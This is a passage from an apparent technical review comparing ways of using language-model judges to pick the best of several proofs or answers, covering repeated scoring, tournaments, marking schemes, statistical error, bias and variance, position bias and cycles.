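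Work from 2026 supports repeated scoring, especially for small judges. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that a single grade from a small Nemotron model was unusable, with about 8 of 90 proofs graded far from the human grade. The average of repeated grades matched an established grading method. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) makes the final choice among up to three proofs by scoring each one 48 times. This design choice doesn't show that a tournament would have done worse.

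Repeated judgements also help only if they differ from one another. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took the most common of sixteen grades, which improved agreement with experts by only about 5% over a single grade. They used nearly deterministic sampling, so the sixteen grades were probably almost identical.

### A reference solution or marking scheme

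ProofGrader judged each proof only five times and still beat both tournaments, so its extra material may well explain the difference. One of its marking schemes is for a problem that asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root. A proof earns 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same place, 2 for deducing that a third has two consecutive zero coefficients, and 2 for showing why that is impossible. A proof that stops after the second step can get at most 3. With this scheme, the judge no longer has to work out for itself how far the proof has got.

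Ma and colleagues measured the effect on 435 other proofs. The table gives the results for o3, with Kendall's tau for the order of the proofs within each problem:

| Material besides the problem and proof | Average error, out of 7 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 0.435 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 0.481 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 0.477 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.502 |

With the extra material, o3's error fell by more than 40%, but its ordering of the proofs improved much less. Without the material, o3 scored proofs 0.9 points too high on average, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which proof ranks highest. The excess was not quite uniform, though. Without the material, o3 gave poor proofs, worth 0 to 2 points, about 1.7 points too many, and gave good proofs, worth 5 to 7, about 0.8 points fewer than it did with the material. This narrowed the gap between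 good and poor proofs by about 2.5 points, which makes selection mistakes more likely.

Some of the benefit may come from matching the experts' conventions. The experts had the same marking schemes at hand when they graded, and o3's accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues gave it a newly generated scheme instead. In the selection test, ProofGrader therefore had the same marking schemes as the experts whose scores decided which method did best.

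On the same 29 problems, Mahdavi and colleagues found that providing a reference proof or marking scheme did not improve scoring or comparison, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. Dekoninck and colleagues had also found that adding the reference solution had little effect on correct-or-incorrect verdicts, changing accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 points across eight judges.

These findings are compatible if the extra material mainly helps a judge award partial credit. *RefGrader* (2025) reports that rubrics built from reference solutions clearly improve partial-credit grading. Ospanov and colleagues, who also used a 0-to-7 scale, found that a reference and marking scheme helped on average but hurt some smaller models, which failed to follow the reference and made up their own arguments.

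A recent result in Grayzel (2026), *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, fits less neatly. Grayzel gave judges a reference solution and asked them, in effect, to pass or fail each proof. Two cheap models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without references, Naik and colleagues found small models up to 10 points behind the leading ones. Grayzel suggests that a judge with a reference has less to work out for itself. That is plausible, though the two studies tested different sets of models.

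The extra material does not make a judge reliable either. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two very hard problems. It accepted seven, all of which had critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgements fixed this. In *RealMath-Eval*, judges had a reference answer and a step-by-step rubric for 224 real students' answers, but their marks still differed from the expert's by two points or more on 26% to 49% of the answers.

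### What counts as a good choice

Dekoninck and colleagues counted how often the chosen proof was correct. Ma and colleagues averaged the experts' scores for the chosen proofs, which also gives a judge credit for picking the best of sixteen proofs when all of them are wrong.

That matters a lot on their 29 problems, because only 14 had any proof that earned at least 6 points. On the other 15, no judge could have picked a correct proof, but a judge that picked proofs worth 3 points instead of 0 would raise the overall average by 15 × 3/29, or about 1.6 points. That is nearly as large as ProofGrader's 1.7-point lead (4.14 against 2.48) over a judge that gave only correct-or-incorrect verdicts.

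Mahdavi and colleagues found evidence of this. Scoring proofs from 0 to 7 did better than correct-or-incorrect verdicts when they measured average points, but had no consistent advantage when they counted correct proofs. They concluded that the finer scale is better at finding "the best incorrect proof". That may be useful to someone who wants a promising draft to repair, but for someone who needs a correct proof, ProofGrader's win over the tournaments is weaker evidence than it seems.

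### Which model judges, and with what prompt

In the two tests with a clear winner, the judge was choosing among its own proofs, which models judge badly. Dekoninck and colleagues compared judges on proofs by four models, and o3 and o4-mini were each least accurate on their own proofs, at 77% and 81%. *TCS-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, describes a selection rule designed to avoid this weakness. A second model writes eight critiques of the first model's proof. If at most half of the critiques accept that proof, the second model's own proof replaces it.

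Self-judging can't explain the conflict by itself, since scoring did worse than comparison in one of these tests and better in the other. A model that is equally lenient towards all its own proofs would still rank them in the same order. Overlooking a particular mistake would do more damage, but it could mislead a model as easily when it compares proofs as when it scores them.

The choice of judge can still decide which method looks better. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on proofs written in a formal language, both singly and in pairs. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the better proof in both orders. Gödel-Prover-SFT got 36.4% on single proofs but only 0.8% on pairs, because it nearly always chose the proof in the same position. RISE-Judge did better on pairs, where it got 32.0%, than on single proofs, where it got 18.9%, although 32.0% is not far above the 25% expected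 from random guessing on pairs.

Results also depend heavily on the prompt. Naik and colleagues tried three prompts for judging single proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and on wrong ones) varied by as much as 27 points. The strictest prompt led models to reject many correct proofs. They raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one benchmark from 75.5% to 85.2% by combining twelve calls that used eight different prompts. A 10-point lead for pairwise comparison could therefore depend on how well the researchers worded the prompt for judging single proofs.

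### Sixty problems and twenty-nine

If a method succeeds on a share p of n problems, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is about 6.5 points with 60 problems and about 9 with 29. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly twice as far in each direction, so a measured 50% on 29 problems is compatible with a true rate from about 32% to 68%. One problem is 3.4 points on the smaller set, and the Swiss tournament's 3-point lead over the knockout on the larger set is a difference of two problems.

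Comparing two methods on the same problems can be more precise, because both fail on the hardest ones and both succeed on the easiest. Only the problems on which they differ matter. If one method alone succeeds on b problems and the other alone on c, the standard error of the gap between them is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

A 10-point gap on 60 problems is a net difference of six problems. If the tournament succeeds on six problems where scoring fails, and scoring succeeds on none where the tournament fails, the standard error is 3.9 points and the gap is unlikely to be chance. If those counts are 15 and 9, the standard error of the same gap is 8.1 points, and chance could easily produce it. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that their differences are significant because every method chose from the same proofs. That reasoning is sound, but how well it supports their conclusion depends on these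 counts. The Swiss tournament also led on their larger set, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Neither repeating an experiment nor adding more proofs per problem removes the uncertainty that comes from testing few problems. Mahdavi and colleagues used eight seeds, which average out the judge's own randomness, but the 29 problems stay the same. *ProofVerifier* (2026) tests selection among 48 proofs for each problem, but it uses only 18 problems, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

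Grayzel's study shows that two models can swap rank when they are tested on more proofs. On 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.0%. On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed 84.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 87.3%.

### A rule that reads no mathematics

Mahdavi and colleagues also found that judges can do well on the Open Proof Corpus without following the proofs. Their rule marks a proof correct only if it contains a line of three dashes and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". This rule was right on 65% of the 292 test proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It works because language models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with dashes.

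The 65% is less striking than it sounds. Dekoninck and colleagues report that 36% of the proofs in the test set are correct, so a judge that rejected every proof would score about 64%, though Mahdavi and colleagues list a lower baseline of 53%. The small classifier they trained on numerical summaries of each problem and proof is a better demonstration. It reached 75%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 71%, even though it could not check an argument step by step.

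These shortcuts don't help a judge much in choosing among eight proofs of one problem by one model. The word "triangle" is in the problem, so it affects all eight equally, and the dashes mainly identify the author, which is the same for all eight. High accuracy on single proofs by many authors is therefore weak evidence that a judge can select well. So is high accuracy in comparing proofs from two different models, since a judge could beat chance by recognising the stronger model's formatting. Even among proofs by one author, either method may favour a proof for being longer or tidier.

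Mahdavi and colleagues built a test set to detect such shortcuts. It contains solutions to hard problems with known final answers, balanced so that a grader can't predict whether an answer is right from the problem or from who wrote the solution. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the experts' verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus. On a separate set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On the balanced set, the share of accepted solutions that were correct went from 60% to 63%, a change small enough to be noise. They suspect that the model had mostly learned to recognise the style of a bad proof, such as missing justifications, and had become little better at following the mathematics.

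## How many comparisons are needed, and what can repetition not fix?

When Mahdavi and colleagues had models judge proofs repeatedly, the gains levelled off at around 32 judgements per proof. Anyone paying for each model call therefore needs to know how to arrange comparisons so that few calls are wasted, and which errors more calls cannot fix.

For 16 answers to one question, common arrangements need anything from 4 calls to 120.

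| Arrangement | Calls | Answers read in total | Judgements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each answer once | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Knockout tournament | 15 | 30 | 1 to 4 |
| All pairs | 120 | 240 | 15 |
| Random groups of four, one round | 4 | 16 | 1 |

A knockout among 16 answers takes 15 calls because each match eliminates one answer until one is left. Doubling the field to 32 answers raises the number of calls to 496 if all pairs are compared, but only about doubles it for the other three arrangements. Calls also differ in size. A judge that sees four answers at once has four times as many to read as a judge that sees one, and usually writes more about them.

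### When one wrong result is enough

Suppose only one of the 16 answers is correct and the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of mixed pairs. In a knockout, that answer has to win four matches in a row, which happens 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time. If the judge gets the correct answer's first match wrong, the seven matches in the later rounds only decide which wrong answer wins.

If the judge compares all pairs instead, the correct answer wins 12 of its 15 matches on average, while a typical wrong answer wins about 7. The correct answer can therefore lose three matches and still finish first. Repeating each knockout match and taking the majority vote uses fewer calls. With three votes per match, the judge is right in 89.6% of mixed pairs and the correct answer survives 64% of the time, for 45 calls. With five votes, it survives 79% of the time, for 75 calls.

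*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that the probability of a knockout of this kind selecting a correct answer can be brought as close to 1 as desired, given two assumptions. The model must have a nonzero chance g of writing a correct answer. The judge must also pick the correct answer with probability at least c, where c is above one half, in every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer. Both assumptions apply to each question separately, so a judge that is right 80% of the time across a benchmark may still violate the second one on many questions.

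With N answers and k votes per match, the guarantee is

P(wrong final answer) ≤ (1 − g)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × exp(−2k(c − 0.5)²)

The first term is the chance that none of the N answers is correct. The second is the number of matches a correct answer has to win, log₂ N rounded up, multiplied by an exponential that is an upper limit on the chance of losing each match. With g = 0.2, N = 16, c = 0.7 and k = 50, the terms are 2.8% and 7.3%, so the tournament fails at most about 10% of the time. It takes 16 calls to write the answers and 750 to compare them. The formula overestimates the risk because it uses a 1.8% chance of a wrong majority in each match, while the actual chance with 50 independent votes is below 0.3%.

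Adding answers while keeping the number of votes fixed also works, but more slowly. Let p be the chance that an answer entering a round is correct. The winner of a match is correct if both answers were correct, or if one was and the judge picked it. If the judge is equally accurate on every mixed pair, the chance for the next round is

p² + 2p(1 − p)c

Starting from p = 0.2 with c = 0.7, this gives 26% after one round, 53% after four rounds (16 answers) and 72% after six (64 answers). Once the figure passes 50%, each doubling of the number of answers removes at least a fifth of the remaining failures.

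If the judge prefers the wrong answer more often than not, a bigger tournament makes the result worse. By the same formula, with c = 0.4, the chance of ending with a correct answer falls from 20% to about 10% with 16 answers and to 6% with 64, so picking an answer at random would be better. Taking a majority of three votes also hurts, lowering the judge's accuracy from 40% to 35%.

### Leagues and the choice of opponents

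A single persuasive wrong answer can break the assumption about every mixed pair. Chen and colleagues therefore also analyse a league, which compares each answer with several random opponents and selects the one with the highest average win rate. The league can still select a correct answer when the judge gets some pairs consistently wrong, as long as some correct answers have a higher average win rate than every wrong one.

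Neither condition implies the other, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a model gives answer A 20% of the time, B 20% and C 60%, and only A is correct. The judge prefers A to each of the others 60% of the time, and prefers B to C 90% of the time. The knockout's condition holds, but the league picks B, which is wrong. B wins 72% of its league matches and A wins 58%, because B does well against the many copies of C. If B were the correct answer instead, the league would be right and the knockout's condition would fail, since B loses to A 60% of the time.

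Chen and colleagues tested the two forms on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 sharing the answering and judging. The two forms performed about equally well. The knockout raised accuracy from 45% with one answer to 55% with 64. With 8 answers, which took about 40 calls, it did better than a majority vote over 64. On questions where the judge's earlier decisions suggested that it favoured correct answers, accuracy in new runs of the knockout rose from 55% to 80% and then levelled off. That is lower than the guarantee implies, but a judge can seem to favour correct answers on a question and still fail on one important pair.

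A league of 16 answers didn't need all 120 pairs. Accuracy stopped rising once each answer had met four or five opponents.

The choice of pairs matters too. Shah and colleagues showed that the error in scores recovered from comparisons depends on how well the compared pairs link the items. If 16 items are arranged in a ring and the judge compares only neighbours, all the items are linked, but those on opposite sides are eight comparisons apart, and each comparison adds noise. In their formula, the upper limit on the squared error is 14 times as high for this ring as for the same number of comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

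Most of the benefit comes from the first few comparisons. Kwok and colleagues tested several tournaments with 20 attempts at each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. A random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. The tournament of Singh and colleagues, which pairs answers with similar results so far, reached 64.6% with 1,400 comparisons across the benchmark, a gain of 12 points, and 65.5% with 9,800. Comparing all pairs, using the averaged scores that Kwok and colleagues recommend, took 13,111 comparisons and reached 67.4%, which is less than 3 points, or two to three tasks, above the result with 1,400.

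### Random errors and systematic ones

Repeating a comparison helps only if the judge favours the right answer in that pair. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) separates the errors that repetition can remove from those it can't.

Take one mixed pair, and let p now be the chance that the judge scores the wrong answer at least as high as the correct one. Let Z be 1 when this happens and 0 when it doesn't, so the average of Z is p. Because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, Z² always equals Z, and the average of Z² is also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Therefore

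p = p² + p(1 − p)

Buvanesh and colleagues call p² the squared bias and p(1 − p) the variance. The variance measures how much the judge's ranking of the two answers changes from one run to the next, so it is zero for a judge that is always right or always wrong. The squared bias is zero only for a judge that is always right.

A judge can compare the same pair three times and take the majority vote. If each vote is independently wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong when two or three votes are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. For p = 0.3 this is 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216, and for p = 0.7 it is 0.441 + 0.343 = 0.784.

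| | Chance of error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair, one vote | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.210 |
| Easy pair, majority of three | 0.216 | 0.047 | 0.169 |
| Misleading pair, one vote | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| Misleading pair, majority of three | 0.784 | 0.615 | 0.169 |

If a question has one pair of each kind, the average error is 50% both before and after voting. The variance has fallen, so repeated runs agree more often, but they are no more accurate. As votes are added, the error approaches 0% on the easy pair and 100% on the misleading pair. The remaining average error is the share of pairs in which the judge usually favours the wrong answer. Getting the same ranking from such a judge many times therefore reveals very little about whether the ranking is right.

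A test by Kwok and colleagues fits this pattern. They had GPT-5.5 rate pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, one successful and one failed. A single judgement put the successful attempt ahead in 74.9% of pairs and tied in 10.9%. The average of sixteen judgements put it ahead in 79.1% and tied in 5.0%. If the 74.9% and 79.1% figures exclude ties, as the description of the test suggests, repetition broke about half the ties, mostly in the right direction, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose slightly, from 14.2% to 15.9%.

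### Scoring in random groups

Buvanesh and colleagues also propose SCORPIO (Scoring Candidates Over Random Partitions), which shuffles the answers and divides them into groups of four. For each group, the model compares the four answers, reasons about each one and rates its correctness from 1 to 10. The method repeats this for several rounds, reshuffling each time, then selects the answer with the highest average rating. With 128 answers, a round takes 32 calls. The groups don't depend on earlier results, so all the rounds could run at the same time, unlike those of a tournament.

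The researchers tested SCORPIO with GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, each judging 128 of its own answers per problem. The problems came from the HMMT mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles. The researchers compared SCORPIO with V1, the tournament of Singh and colleagues, and with pointwise scoring. The pointwise judge scored every answer several times and averaged the scores, a test that Singh and colleagues had left out. The researchers measured cost as the dollar price of all the text the models read and wrote.

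On the mathematics and the puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 percentage points above the better rival's, and it matched that rival's best result for 17% to 41% less money. On LiveCodeBench, all three methods reached a similar peak accuracy, though SCORPIO reached it for 18% less money with GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers averaged over 20 runs, but HMMT has only 30 problems, so each one accounts for more than 3 percentage points.

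One HMMT problem shows an error that repeated scoring could not fix. It asks for the smallest possible value of xyz, given three equations and positive x, y and z. The equations allow two values, 576 and 1/576. Of the 128 answers, 67 gave 576 and 45 gave the correct value, 1/576, so a majority vote would pick the wrong value. The faulty solution assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1, which rules out the smaller value.

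GPT-OSS-20B scored one of these faulty solutions by itself 20 times and gave it a 10 in 19 of them, for an average of 9.95. When the model scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave the solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one group, three solutions gave the answer 576 and one gave 1/576. The model identified the conflict, checked whether the numbers had to be greater than 1, and found that they didn't. It gave the correct solution a 10 and each of the other three a 1.

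This happens because differences between answers show a judge where to look, which also suggests why groups can work better than pairs. On this problem, a wrong answer has a 35% chance of appearing with a correct one in a random pair, but about a 73% chance of appearing with at least one in a random group of four. Larger groups also cost less per rating because the model processes the question and instructions less often, so the same budget covers more rounds.

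Larger groups help only up to a point. Buvanesh and colleagues compared groups of one, two, four and eight, and settled on four. Scoring answers one at a time gave the highest squared bias, and larger groups reduced the variance faster. But on LiveCodeBench, groups of eight had more squared bias than smaller groups, perhaps because the model had too many programs to follow at once.

They also found that random pairs reduced variance faster than V1's pairs of similarly ranked answers, and led to similar or lower ranking error at higher budgets. Singh and colleagues had found that their own pairing rule gave better final accuracy than random pairs, by five problems out of 131. The two studies used different numbers of answers, and SCORPIO averages ratings while V1 averages weighted wins, so the pairing rule may not explain the whole difference. Similarly ranked answers are harder to compare,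 which makes the results noisier, but comparisons between them also decide which answer comes first. V1 had less squared bias than SCORPIO on LiveCodeBench, so its rule may have an advantage there that the extra noise hides.

Groupwise scores can also help decide which unfinished answers to continue. In another experiment, SCORPIO rated partial solutions every 2,048 tokens and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter. A solution dropped by mistake is never completed, so the error is as final as in a knockout. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once raised final accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

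### Does comparison still win at equal cost?

Singh and colleagues reported a large lead for comparison over scoring with equal numbers of calls, but their test did not equalise dollar costs. Scoring used the extra calls to write twice as many answers, while comparison showed the judge 96 answers instead of 32, so either method could have cost more.

When Buvanesh and colleagues used their budget for repeated scores instead of comparisons, pointwise scoring nearly matched pairwise comparison on LiveCodeBench. They used the same 131 problems as one of Singh and colleagues' tests, and one of the same models. Much of comparison's reported lead on code may therefore have come from judging each answer more often. On mathematics and puzzles, repeated scoring did not close the gap, and the solution that scored 9.95 shows why it might never do so.

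Anyone claiming that comparison beats scoring at equal cost therefore needs to define cost and say how the scoring method used its budget. Even dollar cost is an imperfect measure, because it depends on the provider's prices. The researchers priced GPT-OSS-20B at $0.03 per million tokens read and $0.10 per million written. Comparisons would look worse if a provider charged relatively more for reading.

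### What remains after many rounds

No method came close to a perfect judge. SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128, the score a perfect judge would get with 128 answers. Generating more answers doesn't close this gap. For GPT-OSS-20B with V1 on LiveCodeBench, it grew from about 5 points with 8 answers to about 11 with 128. More answers make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they also include more wrong answers that the judge rates highly, and a correct answer has to rank above all of them.

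Buvanesh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that with unlimited rounds of scoring, squared bias would account for 91% to 99% of SCORPIO's remaining ranking error. The measured share after 20 rounds was 66% to 87%. A high share is expected for almost any judge, because with enough repetition the error on nearly every pair approaches 0 or 1 and the variance disappears. The share also doesn't show how large the remaining error is. The change between 10 and 20 rounds is more informative. Variance fell by 19% to 28% while squared bias changed by at most 8%, so doubling the rounds made the rankings more consistent but left nearly the same systematic mistakes.

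The same problem occurred with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and used SCORPIO to choose among them. Its accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and again the variance kept falling while the squared bias did not. The model compared summaries of the attempts instead of the full records, so it may have missed some errors that the summaries left out.

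### A different model as judge

If the remaining errors come from the judge's misconceptions, a judge with different misconceptions might avoid some of them. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues still used Qwen3.5-4B to write the answers but tried other models as judges, with 20 rounds of scoring. Ranking error is the share of mixed pairs in which the wrong answer scored at least as high as the correct one.

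| | Qwen3.5-4B judges itself | GPT-OSS-20B judges |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT, ranking error | 17% | 7% |
| HMMT, correct answer chosen | 67.6% | 75.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, ranking error | 23% | 13% |
| LiveCodeBench, correct answer chosen | 57.0% | 71.6% |

On LiveCodeBench, changing the judge gained almost 15 points, far more than any change of tournament in these studies. But GPT-OSS-20B is also the more capable model, and Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the author's family, reduced bias as well. So the gain may come more from the judge's ability than from its independence.

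Comparing Gemma-4-E4B with Qwen3.5-4B gives better evidence that judges differ in their mistakes, because their squared biases on LiveCodeBench were almost the same. The two still disagreed on 13.9% of mixed pairs. Qwen alone was right on 6.2% of all mixed pairs, and Gemma alone on 7.7%. Combining their scores could correct some of these errors if the judge that is right tends to have the stronger preference.

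Chen and colleagues had already tried mixing judges, with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each making half the comparisons in every match. The mixture did better than either model alone on GPQA, but each model also wrote half the answers, so the gain didn't come only from the judging. Their explanation is that one model may be right 70% of the time on a question where the other can only guess. On average, their comparisons are then right 60% of the time, and because this is above half, more votes help. If the second model were right only 20% of the time, the average would be 45%, and more votes would make the result worse.

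## When does comparison add error?

In a tournament, the judge's choice affects whether the winner of a pair is correct only if the pair is mixed, meaning that one answer is correct and the other is wrong. If each answer to a question is independently correct with probability p, a random pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). Both answers are correct with probability p², and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². The last column of the table shows how often the winner is correct if the judge picks the correct answer in 80% of mixed pairs.

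| p | Both correct | Mixed | Both wrong | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 15% |

Accuracy on a benchmark made only of mixed pairs would be 80% in every row. But when p = 0.1, four-fifths of the pairs contain two wrong answers. The judge still picks a winner, just as witnesses often pick someone from a line-up that doesn't include the culprit, and winning such a pair is no evidence that an answer is correct. Comparison improves on a random pick by 15 percentage points when p = 0.5, but by only about 5 when p = 0.1 or 0.9.

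Estimates based on a model's average success rate can overstate the share of mixed pairs, in which one answer to a question is correct and the other is wrong. Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average success rate is 50%. If every question had that rate, half of all pairs would be mixed, but the true share is 18%.

Letting the judge declare a tie solves only part of the problem. *ConRub-Med* (2026) describes a judge of medical answers that is instructed to return "same" even when two answers are wrong in the same way. "Same" could therefore mean that both answers are acceptable or that both are wrong.

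### Forced choices between near-equals

*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how stable verdicts are when both answers are good. It used 29 questions on subjects from coding to ethics, each with one answer by GPT-4o-mini and one by GPT-4o. Two judges compared each pair 50 times, in random order, and also scored each answer from 1 to 10, 50 times. A pair's flip rate is the share of its comparisons that differ from the most common verdict.

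| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-4.1-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 | 10 |
| Mean gap between the two answers' average scores | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Most of the instability came from 15 of the 29 questions, where the flip rate averaged 23.6%. On the other 14, it averaged 2.9%. At the highest flip rate, 56%, the most common verdict got only 44% of the votes, which was possible because the judges could also declare a tie.

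The study concludes that comparison can produce a winner when the judge's own scores show almost no difference. This is a fair warning, but the scores are weak evidence that the answers were equal, because they averaged above 9 out of 10 and left little room for a better answer to score higher. On the questions with no flips, the judge either detected a difference that its scores didn't show or had a steady bias, perhaps towards its own writing, since GPT-4o-mini wrote one answer in every pair. The GPT-5 judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* could often pick the better of two answers it had scored equally.

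Comparison can produce more wrong verdicts than separate scoring even when it also produces more right ones, because separate scores can tie. *PersEvalBench* (2026) contains 403 pairs of responses in which one response uses a user's history appropriately and the other doesn't. When five judges scored the responses separately, they put 63.0% of pairs in the right order, tied 35.9% and put about 1% in the wrong order. When they compared the responses directly, they were right 89.0% of the time and wrong 11.0%. Comparison would still be more accurate if ties were broken at random. But if tied pairs can go to a human, separate scoring gives far fewer wrong verdicts.

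### When is a flip harmful?

A judge that picks each of two equally good answers half the time has arguably made no mistake. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that flips on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, a quality gap of 0.1 gives the better answer a 52.5% chance of winning, so either result fits the model almost equally well. When the gap is large, the better answer should nearly always win, so a flip is strong evidence of a mistake.

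Six models compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, judging each pair in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B picked the same text in both orders in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their final rankings correlated about equally well with the teachers' ranking (0.68 and 0.69). Gemma's verdicts on the closest pairs almost always flipped when the order was reversed, but its verdicts on pairs that were far apart were more consistent, and those were enough to produce a similar ranking.

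The argument is less reassuring when one answer is correct and the other is wrong, because answers that seem similar to the judge can still differ completely in correctness. For example, the off-by-one program from the run-of-letters problem may look almost identical to a correct one, but a judge that flips between them will choose the broken program half the time.

Flips between two wrong answers matter less, and can even be better than a consistent preference. In an all-pairs tournament among sixteen answers, a single correct answer that wins each of its 15 matches with probability 80% usually finishes first if the verdicts between wrong answers are random. If the judge instead always prefers one particular wrong answer to the other fourteen, that answer gets at least 14 wins. The correct answer must then win at least 14 matches, including the one against this rival, and its chance of finishing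 first falls to about 10%, with ties broken at random.

A lower flip rate is therefore not always an improvement. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, setting the temperature (the amount of randomness in a model's output) to zero cut GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%. That makes a verdict easier to reproduce but no more likely to be right. Rewording the prompt while keeping its meaning changed even the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

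The flips can also be useful. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes using the full pattern of repeated votes, including ties, and learning how to interpret it from a few labelled examples. A 26–24 split would then count as much weaker evidence than a 50–0 result, whereas a majority vote treats them the same.

### Position bias

Many flips come from position bias rather than chance. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) measured this in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* with five models that judged edited images. Repeating the same comparison reversed between 1.0% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model. Swapping the order of the two images reversed many more, up to 60.9% for Qwen3.5. A test that only repeated comparisons in the same order would make Qwen3.5 look fairly reliable.

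The strength and direction of the bias vary by model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs and favoured the second position much less strongly. In Brocai and Becker's tests, Gemma-3-4B chose whichever text came first in essentially every pair on which its verdict changed with the order.

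If the judge says how much better one answer is, two comparisons are enough to estimate the bias. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses verdicts from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let q be the judge's preference for a particular answer and b its bias towards whatever comes first. The two verdicts should then be

answer shown first: q + b

answer shown second: −q + b

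Half the difference between the verdicts is q, the judge's preference for this answer, and half their sum is b, the judge's preference for first place. If the verdicts are +2 and +1, then q = 0.5 and b = 1.5, so the judge slightly prefers this answer but prefers first place much more strongly. The calculation assumes that the steps between verdicts are equal, and it can be wrong when a verdict is at the end of the scale.

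The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and accept a winner only if the two verdicts agree. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer in 95% of mixed pairs when that answer comes first and in 55% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, both are right in 52% of pairs, both are wrong in 2%, and they disagree in about 45%. When they agree, the winner is correct 96% of the time.

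However, someone who has to choose an answer every time gains no accuracy from this rule. Breaking the disagreements at random gives an overall accuracy of 75%, the same as making one comparison in a random order, which takes half as many comparisons. The rule turns errors into ties without finding any more correct answers. Huang and colleagues similarly write that it "filters rather than resolves" the instability. Averaging graded verdicts or side-by-side scores over the two orders can do better, because a strong preference in one order can outweigh a weak one in the other.

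A disagreement also doesn't show that two answers are equally good. Every pair in this example has one correct answer, yet the judge leaves almost half of the pairs undecided.

### Cycles

A judge can also contradict itself across pairs, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking agrees with all three verdicts. If these are the only comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score. A knockout produces a winner, but it is always the answer that sits out the first match. For example, if the judge compares A and B first, A wins and then loses to C.

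If such a cycle contains both correct and wrong answers, exactly one of its verdicts is wrong. For example, if only A is correct, it should beat both other answers, but in a cycle it beats one and loses to the other. If all three answers are correct or all three are wrong, the cycle doesn't affect whether the chosen answer is correct.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions in small groups of answers at a rate of 15.2% when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. Most involved ties: the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred A to C. Strict cycles appear to be much rarer. Brocai and Becker found a rate of 0.0% for all six of their judges, while 3.6% to 29.3% of triples had the contradiction with two ties.

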